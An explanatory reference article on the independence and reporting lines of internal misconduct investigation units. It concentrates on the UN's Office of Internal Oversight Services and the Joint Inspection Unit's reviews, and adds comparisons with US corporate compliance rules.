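# Independence of internal misconduct investigation units and their reporting lines

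## What an investigation unit does and what its independence means

An internal investigation unit establishes the facts when someone accuses a member of an organisation's staff of misconduct. Companies, universities and international bodies have such units or give the work to another office, often human resources. Cases range from false expense claims and petty theft to bribery, sexual harassment and retaliation against people who complain. The investigators work under employment rules. They can demand files and question colleagues, but they cannot arrest or prosecute anyone, and the worst penalty the organisation itself can impose is dismissal. Much of the debate about these units concerns cases in which the accused is senior enough to have some power over the investigators.

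An investigator starts from an allegation and tries to find out whether it is true. Other offices do related work. Auditors check whether accounts, controls and procedures are in order, usually with no suspect in mind. Ethics officers advise staff on what the rules allow, ideally before a breach occurs. An ombudsman helps people settle disputes informally and in confidence, and makes no finding about who was right. These functions overlap in practice, and many international bodies combine audit and investigation, often with evaluation, in a single internal oversight office.

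### OIOS, the Joint Inspection Unit and the United Nations record

The United Nations system has probably left the longest public record of arguments about where such units belong, partly because of an old scandal over money. Catchick's doctoral thesis, *Fraud and Corruption in the International Governmental Organisation* (2013), compares the oversight offices of two international organisations. It recounts how member states worried about the misuse of UN funds and called for an independent body to oversee them, which led to the creation of the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) in 1994. OIOS audits, inspects and investigates the UN Secretariat, the central administration under the Secretary-General, and also conducts investigations for some smaller UN bodies. Other international organisations copied the model, and by the time Catchick wrote, almost every sizeable one had an oversight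 office.

The other reason is the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), an external body of eleven inspectors that covers 28 UN organisations. It has returned to the subject repeatedly. In 2000 it asked for common investigation standards, which a conference of international investigators adopted three years later. A 2006 report on gaps in oversight proposed term limits for heads of oversight offices. In 2011 the inspectors found investigation work scattered over many offices and recommended a single investigation unit for the whole UN system, a proposal that met strong resistance. In the latest full review, *Review of the state of the investigation function*, the inspector Roscher (2020) compared all 28 organisations and checked their arrangements against 14 indicators of independence.

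One inspectorate has put similar questions to the same employers for twenty years and published the answers, so a reader can see which safeguards organisations adopted and which they successfully resisted. Roscher worked from charters, policies, questionnaires and about 220 interviews, so her review is much stronger on what the rules provide than on what happened in particular cases. She also left the JIU's own power to investigate out of her recommendations, saying that the JIU could not be "judge and party".

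### One complaint, from intake to appeal

Suppose a finance assistant in a UN Secretariat department notices that her section chief has claimed expenses for two trips he never made. *Unsatisfactory conduct, investigations and the disciplinary process* (2017), a UN administrative instruction, sets out the procedure for her complaint. The organisation's human resources office still cited it in August 2026.

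The case begins with intake, when the complaint is received and recorded. Staff have a duty to report breaches of the rules. The assistant can write to the head of her department with a copy to OIOS, or to OIOS alone; an anonymous report has to go to OIOS. A department head who receives a complaint must forward it. The copy matters because without it, a department head who valued the section chief could withhold the complaint and nobody else would know it existed. In several other UN organisations, Roscher found, the offices that receive complaints do not pass all of them to the investigators. The inspectors call this a form of fragmentation, meaning that investigation work is spread over several offices with different rules and superiors.

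The next step is a preliminary assessment of whether the complaint is credible and serious enough to investigate. OIOS reads the complaint and either keeps the case or sends it back to the department head. It tends to keep complex fraud and misconduct by senior staff, and to return simple thefts, office disputes and minor misuse of equipment. A case of two false travel claims could go either way. If OIOS keeps the case, the department head must take no further part in it. If OIOS returns the case, the department head does the assessment, and may be judging a manager they chose and rely on.

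The criteria are broad. Under the United Nations instruction, the department head may consider whether the report was made in good faith, how detailed it is, whether an investigation would be likely to find enough evidence, whether an informal settlement would be more suitable, and "any other factor(s) reasonable in the circumstances". A reluctant manager could use that list to justify dropping almost any thinly documented complaint. Many cases end at this stage, perhaps not always for good reasons. OIOS can also distort the outcome by sending back a case it should have kept, and Roscher noted that it does not explain its referrals.

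Whoever made the assessment then decides whether to open an investigation. A department head can open one, close the matter, or respond with a warning, training or a reprimand, but must tell OIOS which option they chose. OIOS is outside the department and can take the case back at any time.

Judges provide a weaker check. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *UNDT/2017/014, Kuai* (2017), a UNICEF staff member complained of harassment and abuse of authority. The agency's oversight office discussed the allegations with him, concluded that they did not merit a comprehensive review and suggested other recourse. The tribunal asked whether the office had followed its procedure, and he had no evidence that it had not. Oversight of the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) is also weak, because complaints about its staff go only to its own head. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2022-UNAT-1232*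 (2022) concerns a man whose complaint involved the OIOS audit division. An Assistant Secretary-General of OIOS told him that there were insufficient grounds for an investigation.

If OIOS opens a case, its professional investigators gather the facts. If a department head opens it, they appoint either an existing investigating body, such as the UN's security service, or a panel, normally of at least two people with training or experience in workplace investigations. For serving staff, the training is usually a five-day course. Panel members sign a declaration that they have no conflict of interest, and where possible one of them ranks at least as high as the accused.

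Investigators have direct access to the organisation's records, except confidential files of the ethics office, the ombudsman, the staff legal assistance office and the medical service. They must collect evidence both for and against the accused, and they are not allowed to decide whether the facts amount to a breach of the law or rules. The section chief must be told in writing, no later than the start of his interview, that he is the subject and what the allegation is. He may bring a colleague as a silent observer, and he has two weeks after the interview to submit a written statement.

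A department head who wanted a mild result would have the most influence before the panel's first interview, when choosing its members and writing its terms of reference, which could confine it to one of the two trips. Panel members need release from their normal duties, so a busy supervisor can leave them too little time to investigate without mentioning the inquiry. Afterwards, they return to ordinary jobs in the same organisation as the person they investigated.

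Where the report goes depends on who wrote it. The United Nations' *Visualization of the Investigation and disciplinary process* (2025) shows that OIOS refers its cases to the Office of Human Resources, whereas a panel's report goes first to the department head, who decides whether the conduct could be misconduct and whether to pass the file on. The department head can therefore stop the case at this point too, although OIOS will have received a copy of the report. Some ordinary employers require more approval. Under the Atlanta Public Schools' *Investigation Procedure*, the employee relations director reviews the investigator's draft, and the documents then go to senior leadership for approval, which is awkward if the complaint is about a senior leader.

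The investigators play little or no part in deciding whether misconduct occurred. At the American university RIT (2025), the investigator writes up factual findings, and human resources determines whether they violate policy and recommends the sanction. At the UN, according to the staff magazine UN Today, the Assistant Secretary-General for Human Resources decides whether to bring charges. The accused section chief then receives the allegations, the report and the supporting documents, and generally has 30 days to answer. The Under-Secretary-General for management, on a recommendation from human resources, decides whether the facts are proven, whether they amount to misconduct and what sanction to impose, from a written censure to dismissal.

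Separating investigation from decision-making protects the accused from an investigator who is also the judge. But it lets officials in the management chain make the final decision within the organisation on the findings of an office that is supposed to be independent of them. Roscher observed that staff often think the investigators control the whole process, so the unit can be blamed for a lenient sanction it had no part in deciding.

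The accused may also be able to end a case by leaving. According to the introduction to the United Nations' *Compendium of disciplinary measures* (2026), the human resources office typically closes a case if the staff member retires or leaves before it ends, unless continuing is in the organisation's interest. The office generally puts a note on the person's file, and someone who resigned during the process cannot be rehired without agreeing to cooperate until it concludes.

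If the section chief stays and loses, he can appeal within 90 days to the Dispute Tribunal, the UN's employment court. A target of harassment or abuse of authority learns the outcome and can challenge the procedure before the tribunal. The finance assistant reported a fraud against the organisation instead, so the United Nations instruction gives her no general right to information about the investigation or its result, and she may well conclude that nothing happened.

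### Four meanings of independence

People who argue about whether a unit is independent often mean different things by "independent". One meaning is *structural autonomy*, which depends on which office houses the unit and who its head reports to. The department head's panel has almost none. OIOS has a good deal, because the General Assembly, the body of all member states, must approve the appointment of its head. Roscher assumes that an investigation unit inside an oversight office is only as independent as the head of that office, so most of her indicators concern that person.

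*Operational independence* is the freedom to open cases, choose the investigators, decide whom to interview, spend the budget and finish the report without anyone's permission. An office can rank high on the organisation chart and still lack this freedom, for example if its head needs the signature of the executive head, the organisation's top official, before opening a case.

*Impartiality* is a quality of the individual investigator. Roscher takes the definition from the professional standards of internal auditors, which call it objectivity and describe it as "an unbiased mental attitude". Friendship with the accused can damage it, as can dislike or the hope of a better job from the accused's allies. Conflict-of-interest declarations cover only the relationships that investigators are willing to disclose.

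*Perceived independence* is how independent staff believe the unit to be, and it affects whether they report misconduct. In a JIU survey for a 2018 review of whistle-blower policies, just over half of the respondents were confident that their organisation could handle misconduct cases effectively. A survey by UN staff associations the same year found that fewer than one in five victims of harassment and similar misconduct had filed a complaint, mostly because they distrusted the system or feared retaliation. Some of Roscher's interviewees thought that investigators were too close to management and pursued junior staff more readily than senior ones. These findings do not prove that the units were biased. The survey questions covered the whole system, including the lawyers and managers who decide what to do with an investigation report, and staff who hear nothing after complaining cannot easily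 tell a biased investigation from a careful one that found too little evidence.

An investigation unit can have some of these qualities without the others. When OIOS closed the complaint that involved its own audit division, no outside manager interfered, so its autonomy and operational independence were intact. The complainant could still reasonably doubt that one part of an office would be impartial about another. Similarly, two conscientious colleagues on a panel may be fair to the section chief, but the finance assistant may not believe it. Moving the unit further from management helps with closeness to managers, the problem staff usually name first, but does not address loyalty among the investigators.

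### Functional and administrative reporting

Most organisations try to secure the unit's independence by splitting its reporting line in two. Functional reporting covers the substance of the work, meaning the unit's mandate, plans and findings, and the appointment and removal of its head. Administrative reporting covers everyday matters such as leave, expenses and office rules.

In an organisation where a director-general answers to a council of member states, the head of investigations might report functionally to the council, which approved his appointment, reads his annual report and alone can remove him. He might report administratively to the director-general, whose office approves his holidays and travel, because a council that meets a few times a year cannot sign travel forms. If he receives a complaint about the director-general's deputy, he may want to fly to a field office to copy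 a computer before anyone wipes it. An administrative decision by the director-general's office, such as taking three weeks to approve the ticket or refusing it to save money, could then change the findings. The council might not hear about that decision until the next annual report, or might never hear about it.

An investigation unit depends on the organisation for money and access to files, and it may have to investigate the people who control both. Oversight offices come under the same budget processes and personnel policies as the rest of the organisation, which in Roscher's words "can open the door to all sorts of interference". When she asked representatives of oversight offices about management's role in their recruitment and administration, they raised no major concerns. They told her that they could take a problem to the executive head and, if necessary, to the oversight committee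 or the governing body (the member states or board above the executive head). This is reassuring about ordinary friction, but less so if the problem is the executive head.

An investigation unit outside the organisation would still depend on others for its budget, its mandate and access to files. Access is a serious matter in an international organisation, because diplomatic immunities give such bodies, as Catchick puts it, a measure of sovereignty over their own internal affairs. Roscher therefore treats full independence as an aspiration even for the single system-wide unit that the JIU proposed in 2011, because that unit's independence would also depend on its funding, reporting lines and staff.

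Independence also has a drawback, because a unit that no manager can influence still has power over people's careers, and someone has to be able to correct it. Catchick found several gaps in how oversight offices answer for their own conduct, and concluded that only the member states could make the rule changes needed to close some of them.

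## Where the unit sits: human resources, legal, compliance or an oversight office

Where an organisation places its own investigators affects which complaints they see and whose interests their superior has to look after. Human resources, the legal department, compliance and internal audit could each plausibly do the work. Some organisations pay an outside provider instead. The United Nations system has examples of every arrangement, often several within one agency.

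### Human resources

Human resources staff know the employment rules, hold the personnel files and regularly deal with the quarrels between colleagues that lead to many complaints. They can sometimes settle a dispute before it becomes a case, for example by moving one person to another team. Harassment complaints in particular tend to go to them. Fox, Münch and Othman (2000), in *Strengthening the Investigations Function in United Nations System Organizations*, found that many UN bodies had adopted separate rules on sexual harassment, which often gave these cases to human resources.

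Placing the unit in human resources is a problem because human resources works for management. The department may have recruited the director it is investigating, and may be advising him on how to handle the person who complained. At the UN Secretariat, human resources also recommends the sanction.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has tried to reduce this problem through an agreement with its staff union. Its human resources department handles complaints of harassment and sexual harassment, while its internal oversight office investigates fraud and corruption. Instead of using its own employees as investigators, the department hires outsiders from a pool that the ILO and the union have agreed on in advance. The arrangement is part of a collective agreement (ILO Staff Union, 2014), so the ILO cannot change it without negotiating again. This gives the union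 some say over who investigates, which staff who complain to an ordinary oversight office do not have. However, human resources still receives the complaint and makes the preliminary assessment, so a management office decides which cases the independent investigators get.

### The legal department

Lawyers know what evidence a tribunal will accept and what rights the accused has. This knowledge matters because staff often challenge disciplinary sanctions and sometimes win. Roscher reported an analysis of appeals decided between January 2010 and March 2019. The UN Appeals Tribunal upheld the sanction in 57 of 72 judgments. The ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which also hears cases from agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), upheld it in 36 of 66. Unproven facts were the reason for only 6 of the 15 reversals at the Appeals Tribunal and 7 of the 30 at the ILO's. The rest had causes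 such as faulty procedure or an excessive sanction. Some of these mistakes happened after the investigators had finished, so the figures support legal advice during a case more than they support putting lawyers in charge of it.

A legal department has its own conflict of interest, since its client is the organisation and in practice managers give it instructions. If the accused or the complainant goes to a tribunal, lawyers who investigated the case may also have to defend what the organisation did. In the procedure that Roscher describes as ideal, a separate legal review follows the investigation, so a legal office that had investigated would be reviewing its own work.

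Few UN bodies assign misconduct investigations to their lawyers. UN-Habitat, the agency for cities and housing, included its legal office, executive office and panels of staff among the bodies that could investigate. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, the Secretary-General can give a case to the director of legal affairs or the director of administration if the oversight office has a conflict of interest.

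### Compliance and ethics offices

A compliance office writes rules, trains staff and often runs the hotline, so it already receives many complaints. Its staff also know which rules people find confusing and which departments keep getting into trouble. But an investigation may reveal that the rules or the training were bad. A compliance officer who designed the approval process for travel claims has a reason to blame a false claim on one dishonest employee rather than the process. Auditors try to avoid this conflict by staying out of the design and operation of controls, and Roscher groups investigators with auditors for the same reason.

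Staff also go to ethics officers for confidential advice, and an employee who is unsure whether a gift was allowed may hesitate to ask the person who registers accusations.

WHO divides the handling of misconduct complaints between two offices. Its Office of Compliance and Risk Management and Ethics manages the hotline, assesses complaints and can decide that an investigation is necessary. The case then goes to the internal oversight office, which also receives and assesses complaints directly. Professional investigators therefore handle every formal investigation, but the two offices may apply different standards when deciding which complaints to investigate.

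Under rules the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) issued in 2019, its Ethics Officer registers reports of fraud and similar offences, checks whether they are credible and advises the Secretary-General on what to do. The Secretary-General must approve every investigation and can assign it to a body other than the oversight office. Roscher concluded that this arrangement seriously compromised the oversight office's role.

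### Internal audit and oversight offices

Most UN organisations place their investigators in an internal oversight office, alongside their auditors. The United Nations Development Programme has an Office of Audit and Investigations whose investigators receive all complaints, assess them and decide which to pursue. Such an office usually has a charter, a right to see records and access to the governing body, and it works under professional standards that outsiders can check it against.

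Auditors and investigators can also help each other. An auditor who notices that one supplier wins every tender can alert an investigator, and an investigator who finds forged invoices can tell the auditors which control failed. Roscher found that in most organisations they exchange such information informally. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has gone further by creating a service inside its oversight office to analyse findings from both audits and investigations.

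Auditors mostly follow an annual plan, whereas investigators have to react to whatever comes in. The United Nations' *Internal oversight*, a document on the proposed budget for 2026, shows that OIOS planned 62 audit assignments for that year and expected to open about 569 investigations.

Fox and colleagues reported that participants at a conference of international investigators in Rome in 2000 disagreed about whether internal auditors should keep handling investigations. Some thought that this could damage the audit work, and some organisations seemed to have combined the two functions only because they lacked money. Auditors increasingly wanted managers to see them as helpful advisers, which is difficult if they might later investigate those managers. They also had little experience of complaints that do not involve money, such as harassment. Investigators also face a conflict of interest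 when they look into a fraud that their audit colleagues should have noticed.

Hiring specialists has answered part of this objection. By 2020 twelve organisations had dedicated investigation units inside their oversight offices, and three more had individual investigator posts. But these specialists still work under the same head as the auditors, and that person may have to choose between funding a planned audit and funding an unexpected case.

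### Fragmentation and the proposal to end it

In 2000 Fox and colleagues found only two organisations that gave the whole investigation function to a single internal office, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Even this count seems too high, because a grievance panel at WMO formally had the mandate for harassment cases until January 2020. In her own review Roscher identified nine organisations, including UNDP, UNHCR, UNICEF and the World Food Programme, in which the oversight office handled intake, preliminary assessment, the decision to open a case and the investigation. Elsewhere other offices still did part of the work. The table gives the arrangements at seven organisations.

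| Organisation | Who acted besides the oversight office | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| UNRWA (Palestine refugees) | Field and department directors, and the agency's head | Opened and ran their own investigations, after advice from intake committees |
| UNOPS (project services) | Human resources | Decided whether complaints of harassment, discrimination and abuse of authority went to the investigators |
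| IMO (shipping) | Human resources | Handled harassment complaints and appointed panels of at least two trained staff |
| ITU (telecommunications) | The Secretary-General | Assessed harassment complaints and could set up a commission of inquiry |
| WIPO (intellectual property) | The Director-General | Decided whether complaints of harassment and discrimination needed an investigation |
| WMO (weather), until January 2020 | A Joint Grievance Panel | Received harassment complaints, with authority to investigate them |
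| ICAO (civil aviation), until June 2020 | The Ethics Officer and an Investigations Committee | Reviewed complaints and decided whether to open an investigation |

Harassment and abuse of authority are the complaints that organisations most often leave outside the oversight office, and the accused is often the complainant's manager. At WIPO and ITU, the executive head personally decided which of these complaints went forward, including any about the head's own close colleagues.

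Ten organisations split the intake or preliminary assessment of complaints between offices. Roscher considered this as serious as splitting the investigations, although it attracts less notice. If complaints end at different offices, nobody can count them all or compare how the offices treat similar ones.

At the UN Secretariat, OIOS's investigation manual does not directly apply to the staff panels and security officers who investigate cases that OIOS sends back. Roscher also found too few experienced staff willing to serve on panels, and judged that lay investigators still did worse work despite better training. Mistakes at this stage can spoil the disciplinary case that follows.

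Some of the people Roscher interviewed defended the arrangement. Security officers often have police experience and can handle a petty theft or a traffic accident without specialists. In a remote mission, waiting for OIOS to review a complaint could delay the first steps. Moving everything to OIOS would require about 25 more investigators at an estimated $4 million a year. This estimate leaves out the time that panels and human resources officers would save, so Roscher suggested a study comparing the added costs with those savings. On balance, she preferred the move.

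The inspectors had earlier accepted that managers would take part in investigations. In 2000 Fox and colleagues wrote that managers naturally tend to play down allegations in their own area, because an investigation disrupts their work and embarrasses them. But they thought excluding managers altogether was neither possible nor desirable, since dealing with misconduct is part of managing people, and they recommended training them. Later reviews recommended taking the work away from managers. The Secretariat has since made training compulsory for panel members, which addresses incompetence but does not help when a department head is reluctant to learn of misconduct.

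In Recommendation 3, Roscher recommended that the governing bodies, by the end of 2022, require every organisation to move intake, preliminary assessment, the decision to open a case and the investigation itself into its oversight office, whatever the type of misconduct. She made an exception for complaints of retaliation, which have their own procedure.

The organisations only partly supported Roscher's recommendations in their replies, which the Secretary-General sent to the General Assembly in January 2021. Some said they could not predict the result of negotiations where a collective agreement fixed the procedure, as at the ILO. Others disagreed that investigators must do all fact-finding, and wanted to keep using human resources officials, lay panels and outside experts for suitable cases. Smaller organisations with decentralised management wanted a cost-benefit analysis and a pilot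 project first.

There are some good reasons to leave harassment complaints outside an oversight office. Many involve people who have to keep working together, and a formal investigation can make their relationship worse. Where a staff union has negotiated the procedure, moving it to an oversight office could also remove a safeguard that staff value. However, human resources can still offer mediation after an independent office has recorded and assessed the complaint. The Secretariat has moved towards consolidation for the gravest cases, and since 2019 OIOS has kept all complaints of sexual harassment and sexual exploitation and abuse. The UN General Assembly welcomed a specialised OIOS team for sexual harassment complaints in *Report on the activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services*, a resolution from its 2020–21 session.

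Roscher (2021) conceded in her May *Statement to the Fifth Committee of the General Assembly* that one model might not suit every organisation. But she told the committee, which handles the UN's budget and administration, that this was no reason to leave the fragmentation as it was.

Some organisations had already started making changes in 2020, when WMO dissolved its grievance panel, ICAO decided to give its investigations to OIOS, and UNRWA began to set up a central intake unit. The Secretariat has been slower and was still citing its 2017 instruction in August 2026, more than three years after the deadline in Recommendation 3.

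### Outside firms and borrowed investigators

A small organisation may have too few cases to keep an investigator busy. Fox and colleagues reported that one senior official thought his internal auditors could handle the few cases each year, mostly false claims for staff benefits. The inspectors warned against such overconfidence, citing a large fraud at the headquarters of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

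Six of the 21 organisations that the JIU reviewed in 2011 had no professional investigator posts: ICAO, IMO, ITU, WMO, the Universal Postal Union (UPU) and the World Tourism Organization. Roscher found no progress at any of them nine years later. IMO and WMO each had about 400 personnel, and the World Tourism Organization about 140, so a full-time investigator was hard to justify. In 2020 the Secretary-General of ITU proposed an investigator's post in his own office, under his supervision, but the governing council postponed the decision. Roscher welcomed hiring a professional but suggested putting all investigative work in the oversight office instead.

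The Universal Postal Union (UPU), which coordinates international mail, uses a private firm for misconduct investigations. Its governing body decided in 2010 to outsource internal audit, and the contract includes investigations. The UPU selects the firm by tender for a single six-year contract that cannot be renewed, which should reduce the firm's incentive to please the UPU. The firm charges by the case for investigations and handles allegations referred by officials such as the Director-General, the human resources director or the Ethics Officer.

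Hiring a private firm keeps the investigators well separated from the staff, but the firm cannot act on its own. It does not receive every complaint, and it needs the executive head's consent to open a case, because the contract covers only services that the UPU has agreed and budgeted for in advance. Roscher therefore rejected the model for the UPU and recommended an agreement with another UN organisation's investigators, who would receive complaints directly and decide which to investigate. For IMO and WMO, she accepted using a private firm case by case, but only if no UN body would help.

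UN-Women, the agency for gender equality, already uses outside investigators in this way. It has its own office for audit and evaluation, but it used UNDP's investigators until 2017 and has used OIOS since 2018. UNAIDS, the joint programme on HIV, relies on WHO's oversight office. The client normally pays the costs of an agreed number of cases. The investigators do not depend on the client's managers for promotion, and they handle enough cases to stay in practice. Some of Roscher's interviewees objected that outsiders would not understand another organisation's mandate and procedures. She was unconvinced and cited UN-Women and ICAO as successes. ICAO is weak evidence because it had only just agreed to hand all its investigations to OIOS.

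### One unit for the whole UN system

The JIU's 2011 proposal for a single investigation unit would have extended this pooling to every organisation. The inspectors expected it to help small agencies in particular, and to bring common standards, better careers for investigators and more expertise in complex cases. Supporters whom Roscher interviewed also thought that separating investigators completely from the managers they might have to investigate would increase staff confidence.

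Opponents argued that the unit would have to apply different procedures to similar cases, because the organisations have different rules. They also said that a serious case at a small agency might wait behind larger frauds elsewhere, that investigators would lose touch with the auditors and the organisation they were investigating, and that staff would lose a local source of training and advice.

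The objection about different rules is stronger than the existing agreements suggest. The UN Appeals Tribunal requires clear and convincing evidence of misconduct when dismissal is possible, and for lighter sanctions the Secretariat's rules require only that misconduct be more likely than not. The ILO's tribunal requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for any disciplinary sanction. UN-Women and ICAO are under the UN Appeals Tribunal, as is the Secretariat, which OIOS mainly serves, while UNAIDS and WHO are under the ILO's tribunal. The borrowing that Roscher described as working was therefore between organisations with the same standard of proof. The agreement that OIOS and the World Tourism Organization were negotiating in 2020 would be a better test, because that agency is under the ILO's tribunal.

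The proposal also needed the consent of every governing body, a new treaty-like agreement between states, and a transfer of staff and money. Roscher decided not to put it forward again. Many interviewees preferred closer cooperation through the existing network of UN investigation offices, and some wanted a smaller joint unit only for sexual harassment and sexual exploitation cases. Cooperation is also limited by the UN legal office's advice against joint interviews of UN personnel by investigators from different bodies.

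### Compliance chiefs and general counsel in American companies

In American companies, the debate over where the unit should sit is mostly about whether the chief compliance officer should report to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer. The compliance officer's staff often run the hotline and many of the investigations.

The main argument for placing the unit in the legal department is legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court if their purpose is legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to what employees told company lawyers during an internal inquiry into payments to foreign officials. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a federal appeals court applied it to a defence contractor's investigation in which non-lawyers did the interviews, because they worked under the legal department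 and obtaining legal advice was one of the inquiry's significant purposes. A company whose investigators work under its lawyers can therefore investigate frankly with less fear that an opponent will obtain the file.

Legal privilege does not settle where the unit should report. It protects communications but not the underlying facts, and a compliance chief who reports to the board can still ask a lawyer to direct a sensitive case. The privilege also belongs to the company, so the people who control the company decide whether to waive it. If the accused is the chief executive, who will usually have chosen the general counsel, secrecy may protect the executive as much as the company.

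US federal judges use the Sentencing Guidelines to calculate fines for convicted companies, and an effective compliance programme can reduce the fine. Under section 8B2.1, the person who runs the programme day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or a board committee. The section does not prevent this person from reporting to the general counsel.

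A company can lose its reduction when senior managers commit crimes, but a 2010 amendment lets it keep the reduction if it meets four conditions. The compliance chief must have express authority to report personally to the board, promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about the programme. The programme must have detected the offence before outsiders did, the company must have reported it promptly to the authorities, and nobody who ran the programme may have been involved.

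The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, revised in September 2024, lists questions for prosecutors. They consider whether compliance is part of the legal department, a business unit or neither, whom it reports to, and whether its staff can reach the board directly. They also consider who decides which complaints to investigate and who chooses the investigators. The Justice Department lets companies choose their own structure, but they have to be able to explain their choice.

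In its voluntary *General Compliance Program Guidance* for health care, published in November 2023, the inspector general of the US health department recommends that the compliance officer report to the board, or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. The officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, or give the company legal or financial advice. The inspector general had already imposed similar terms in settlements for years. In 2009, for example, the drug company Pfizer agreed that its compliance chief would not be subordinate to its general counsel or chief financial officer.

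Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee, which consists of independent directors, to set up procedures for receiving and handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to raise these concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee can let the compliance department or an outside hotline firm collect the complaints, but it remains responsible for the procedure. The duty does not extend to harassment, so the same law leaves the company free to send a harassment complaint to human resources, even if the complaint is about the chief executive.

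## Who appoints, removes and hears the head of the unit

An internal oversight office gives investigators a superior who does not run the departments they investigate. But if the executive head alone can hire and dismiss that superior, the investigators again depend on a manager whose close colleagues they may have to investigate. The United Nations tried to weaken this dependence when it created OIOS in 1994, and its member states and officials have argued about the wording it used ever since.

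### Resolution 48/218 B and the head of OIOS

The General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) through resolution 48/218 B on 29 July 1994. *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1994), the United Nations bulletin that announced the office to staff, reproduces the resolution's main provisions. OIOS has "operational independence under the authority of the Secretary-General". It can start any investigation within its mandate without asking for clearance. The Secretary-General can request work from the office but cannot forbid it to act.

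The Secretary-General chooses the head of OIOS after consulting the member states, and the Assembly has to approve the choice. The draft text in the United Nations' *Programme budget implications of the draft resolution* (1994) required the head to be an expert in a field such as auditing, investigations or law. It also required the Secretary-General to consider geographic rotation, so that two people from the same country would not normally hold the post in a row. Rotation makes it harder for one government to keep the post, but it can also rule out the best candidate because of their nationality.

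The head serves a single five-year term, and the Secretary-General can end it early only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. A Secretary-General who wanted to remove the head during an awkward investigation would therefore need a reason that the member states accepted. The ban on renewal also prevents a Secretary-General from putting pressure on the head by hinting that the contract might not be renewed, which would require neither a reason nor a vote.

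OIOS reports on its work once a year. The Secretary-General must pass the report to the Assembly as received and can only add separate comments. The report must list the recommendations that the Secretary-General rejected, with his reasons, and any case in which someone refused to give OIOS information, so if a department blocks an investigation, member states should learn of it from the next report.

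The two halves of the phrase "operational independence under the authority of the Secretary-General" support different views of who is in charge. The draft of mid-July 1994 had only "independence", and the text that the Assembly adopted two weeks later added "operational". The addition suggests that the office is free in how it does its work but not free to run itself as a separate organisation. The UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolution 48/218 B* (2000), adopted in December 1999, confirmed this reading. It tied operational independence to the performance of oversight functions and required OIOS to recruit and promote staff under the ordinary UN rules. The Assembly repeated the narrower formula after considering the office's report for 2012–13.

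The two readings conflicted when Inga-Britt Ahlenius, head of OIOS until July 2010, wanted to fill a vacancy by appointing Robert Appleton to lead her investigations division. Appleton, a former US federal prosecutor, had run the Procurement Task Force, a temporary unit that investigated corruption in UN peacekeeping and produced an unprecedented number of misconduct findings. Advisers to the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, blocked the appointment. In a press article that Global Policy Forum republished, they said that Ahlenius had not properly considered female candidates and that the final choice was Ban's.

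Ahlenius replied in a report she wrote on leaving office, accusing Ban of undermining the independence of OIOS by rejecting her choice of Appleton, according to Reuters' *Ex-United Nations official Inga-Britt Ahlenius is critical of Ban Ki-moon's leadership*. She also accused him of setting up a competing internal investigation operation, according to UN News' *Ban welcomes approval of new chief for UN's in-house watchdog*. Ban's spokesman answered, in UN News' *Ban says constructive criticism welcome as he reviews accusations* (2010), that operational independence "does not mean being above the rules that apply to all of us". Ban's rule for senior posts required at least three candidates, including at least one woman.

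Both sides had a reasonable argument. The rule on candidates applied to every UN department, and the Assembly had explicitly placed OIOS under the ordinary recruitment rules. But the division that investigates senior Secretariat officials could not choose its own director unless the most senior of those officials agreed. The grade of the post probably mattered too. Roscher found that by 2020 the head of OIOS could appoint staff up to grade D-1. That covered most of the investigators but not their director, since Appleton would have been a D-2, one grade higher.

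Because Ahlenius was limited to a single term, she had no renewal to lose and could publish a scathing account of her superior. But she did so as she left, when she could no longer use the attention to get her candidate appointed.

A year later, the UN Appeals Tribunal (2011) held that the Secretary-General has no power to influence the contents or procedures of an individual OIOS report. The Dispute Tribunal cannot interfere with them either. But the judges accepted that resolution 48/218 B calls for the Secretary-General to be involved in the office's budget and in oversight functions in general. The ruling protects individual cases from direct orders, but leaves the Secretary-General some influence over how much OIOS can do and who does it.

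The UN General Assembly has kept the conditions it set in 1994. In its *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions 48/218 B* (2025), it reiterated the five-year non-renewable term and asked the Secretary-General to apply the resolution in full to future appointments. It plans to review OIOS again at its 84th session, which begins in 2029.

### The 14 indicators of independence

Outside the Secretariat, each UN organisation has its own rules for the head of its oversight office. Roscher compared them in 2020 using 14 indicators. No accepted standard of independence for investigators existed, so she developed the indicators from the internal auditors' definition and earlier JIU reports. The table groups the indicators by subject.

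| Subject | Indicator | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The governing body approves or advises on both | Approval at seven organisations, advice at a few others |
| | The audit and oversight committee approves or advises on both | Approval only at WIPO, advice at most others with a committee |
| Tenure | Term limits, and restrictions on later jobs | Term limits at eleven, formal job restrictions at eight |
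| Reporting | Annual report to the governing body | All except IMO |
| | Annual report to the committee | Required by the charters of ten |
| | Statement in the annual report that nobody interfered | Most, though WHO made it only orally |
| Opening cases | No need for the executive head's approval | All except ICAO, ITU and UPU |
| Access | Unrestricted access to the governing body | Missing at twelve |
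| | Unrestricted access to the committee | Missing at UNHCR and WHO |
| Committee's powers | Its mandate includes investigations | Not at ICAO, ITU or UNIDO |
| | It reviews the office's independence and mandate | Not at UNHCR, ICAO or WHO |
| | It reviews the office's budget and staffing | Not in the committee's terms at UN-Women, UNIDO, WHO or WIPO |
| | It reviews the office's performance | Not at UNOPS or UNIDO |
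| | It issues recommendations about investigations | Not at UNICEF, WFP, ICAO or UNIDO |

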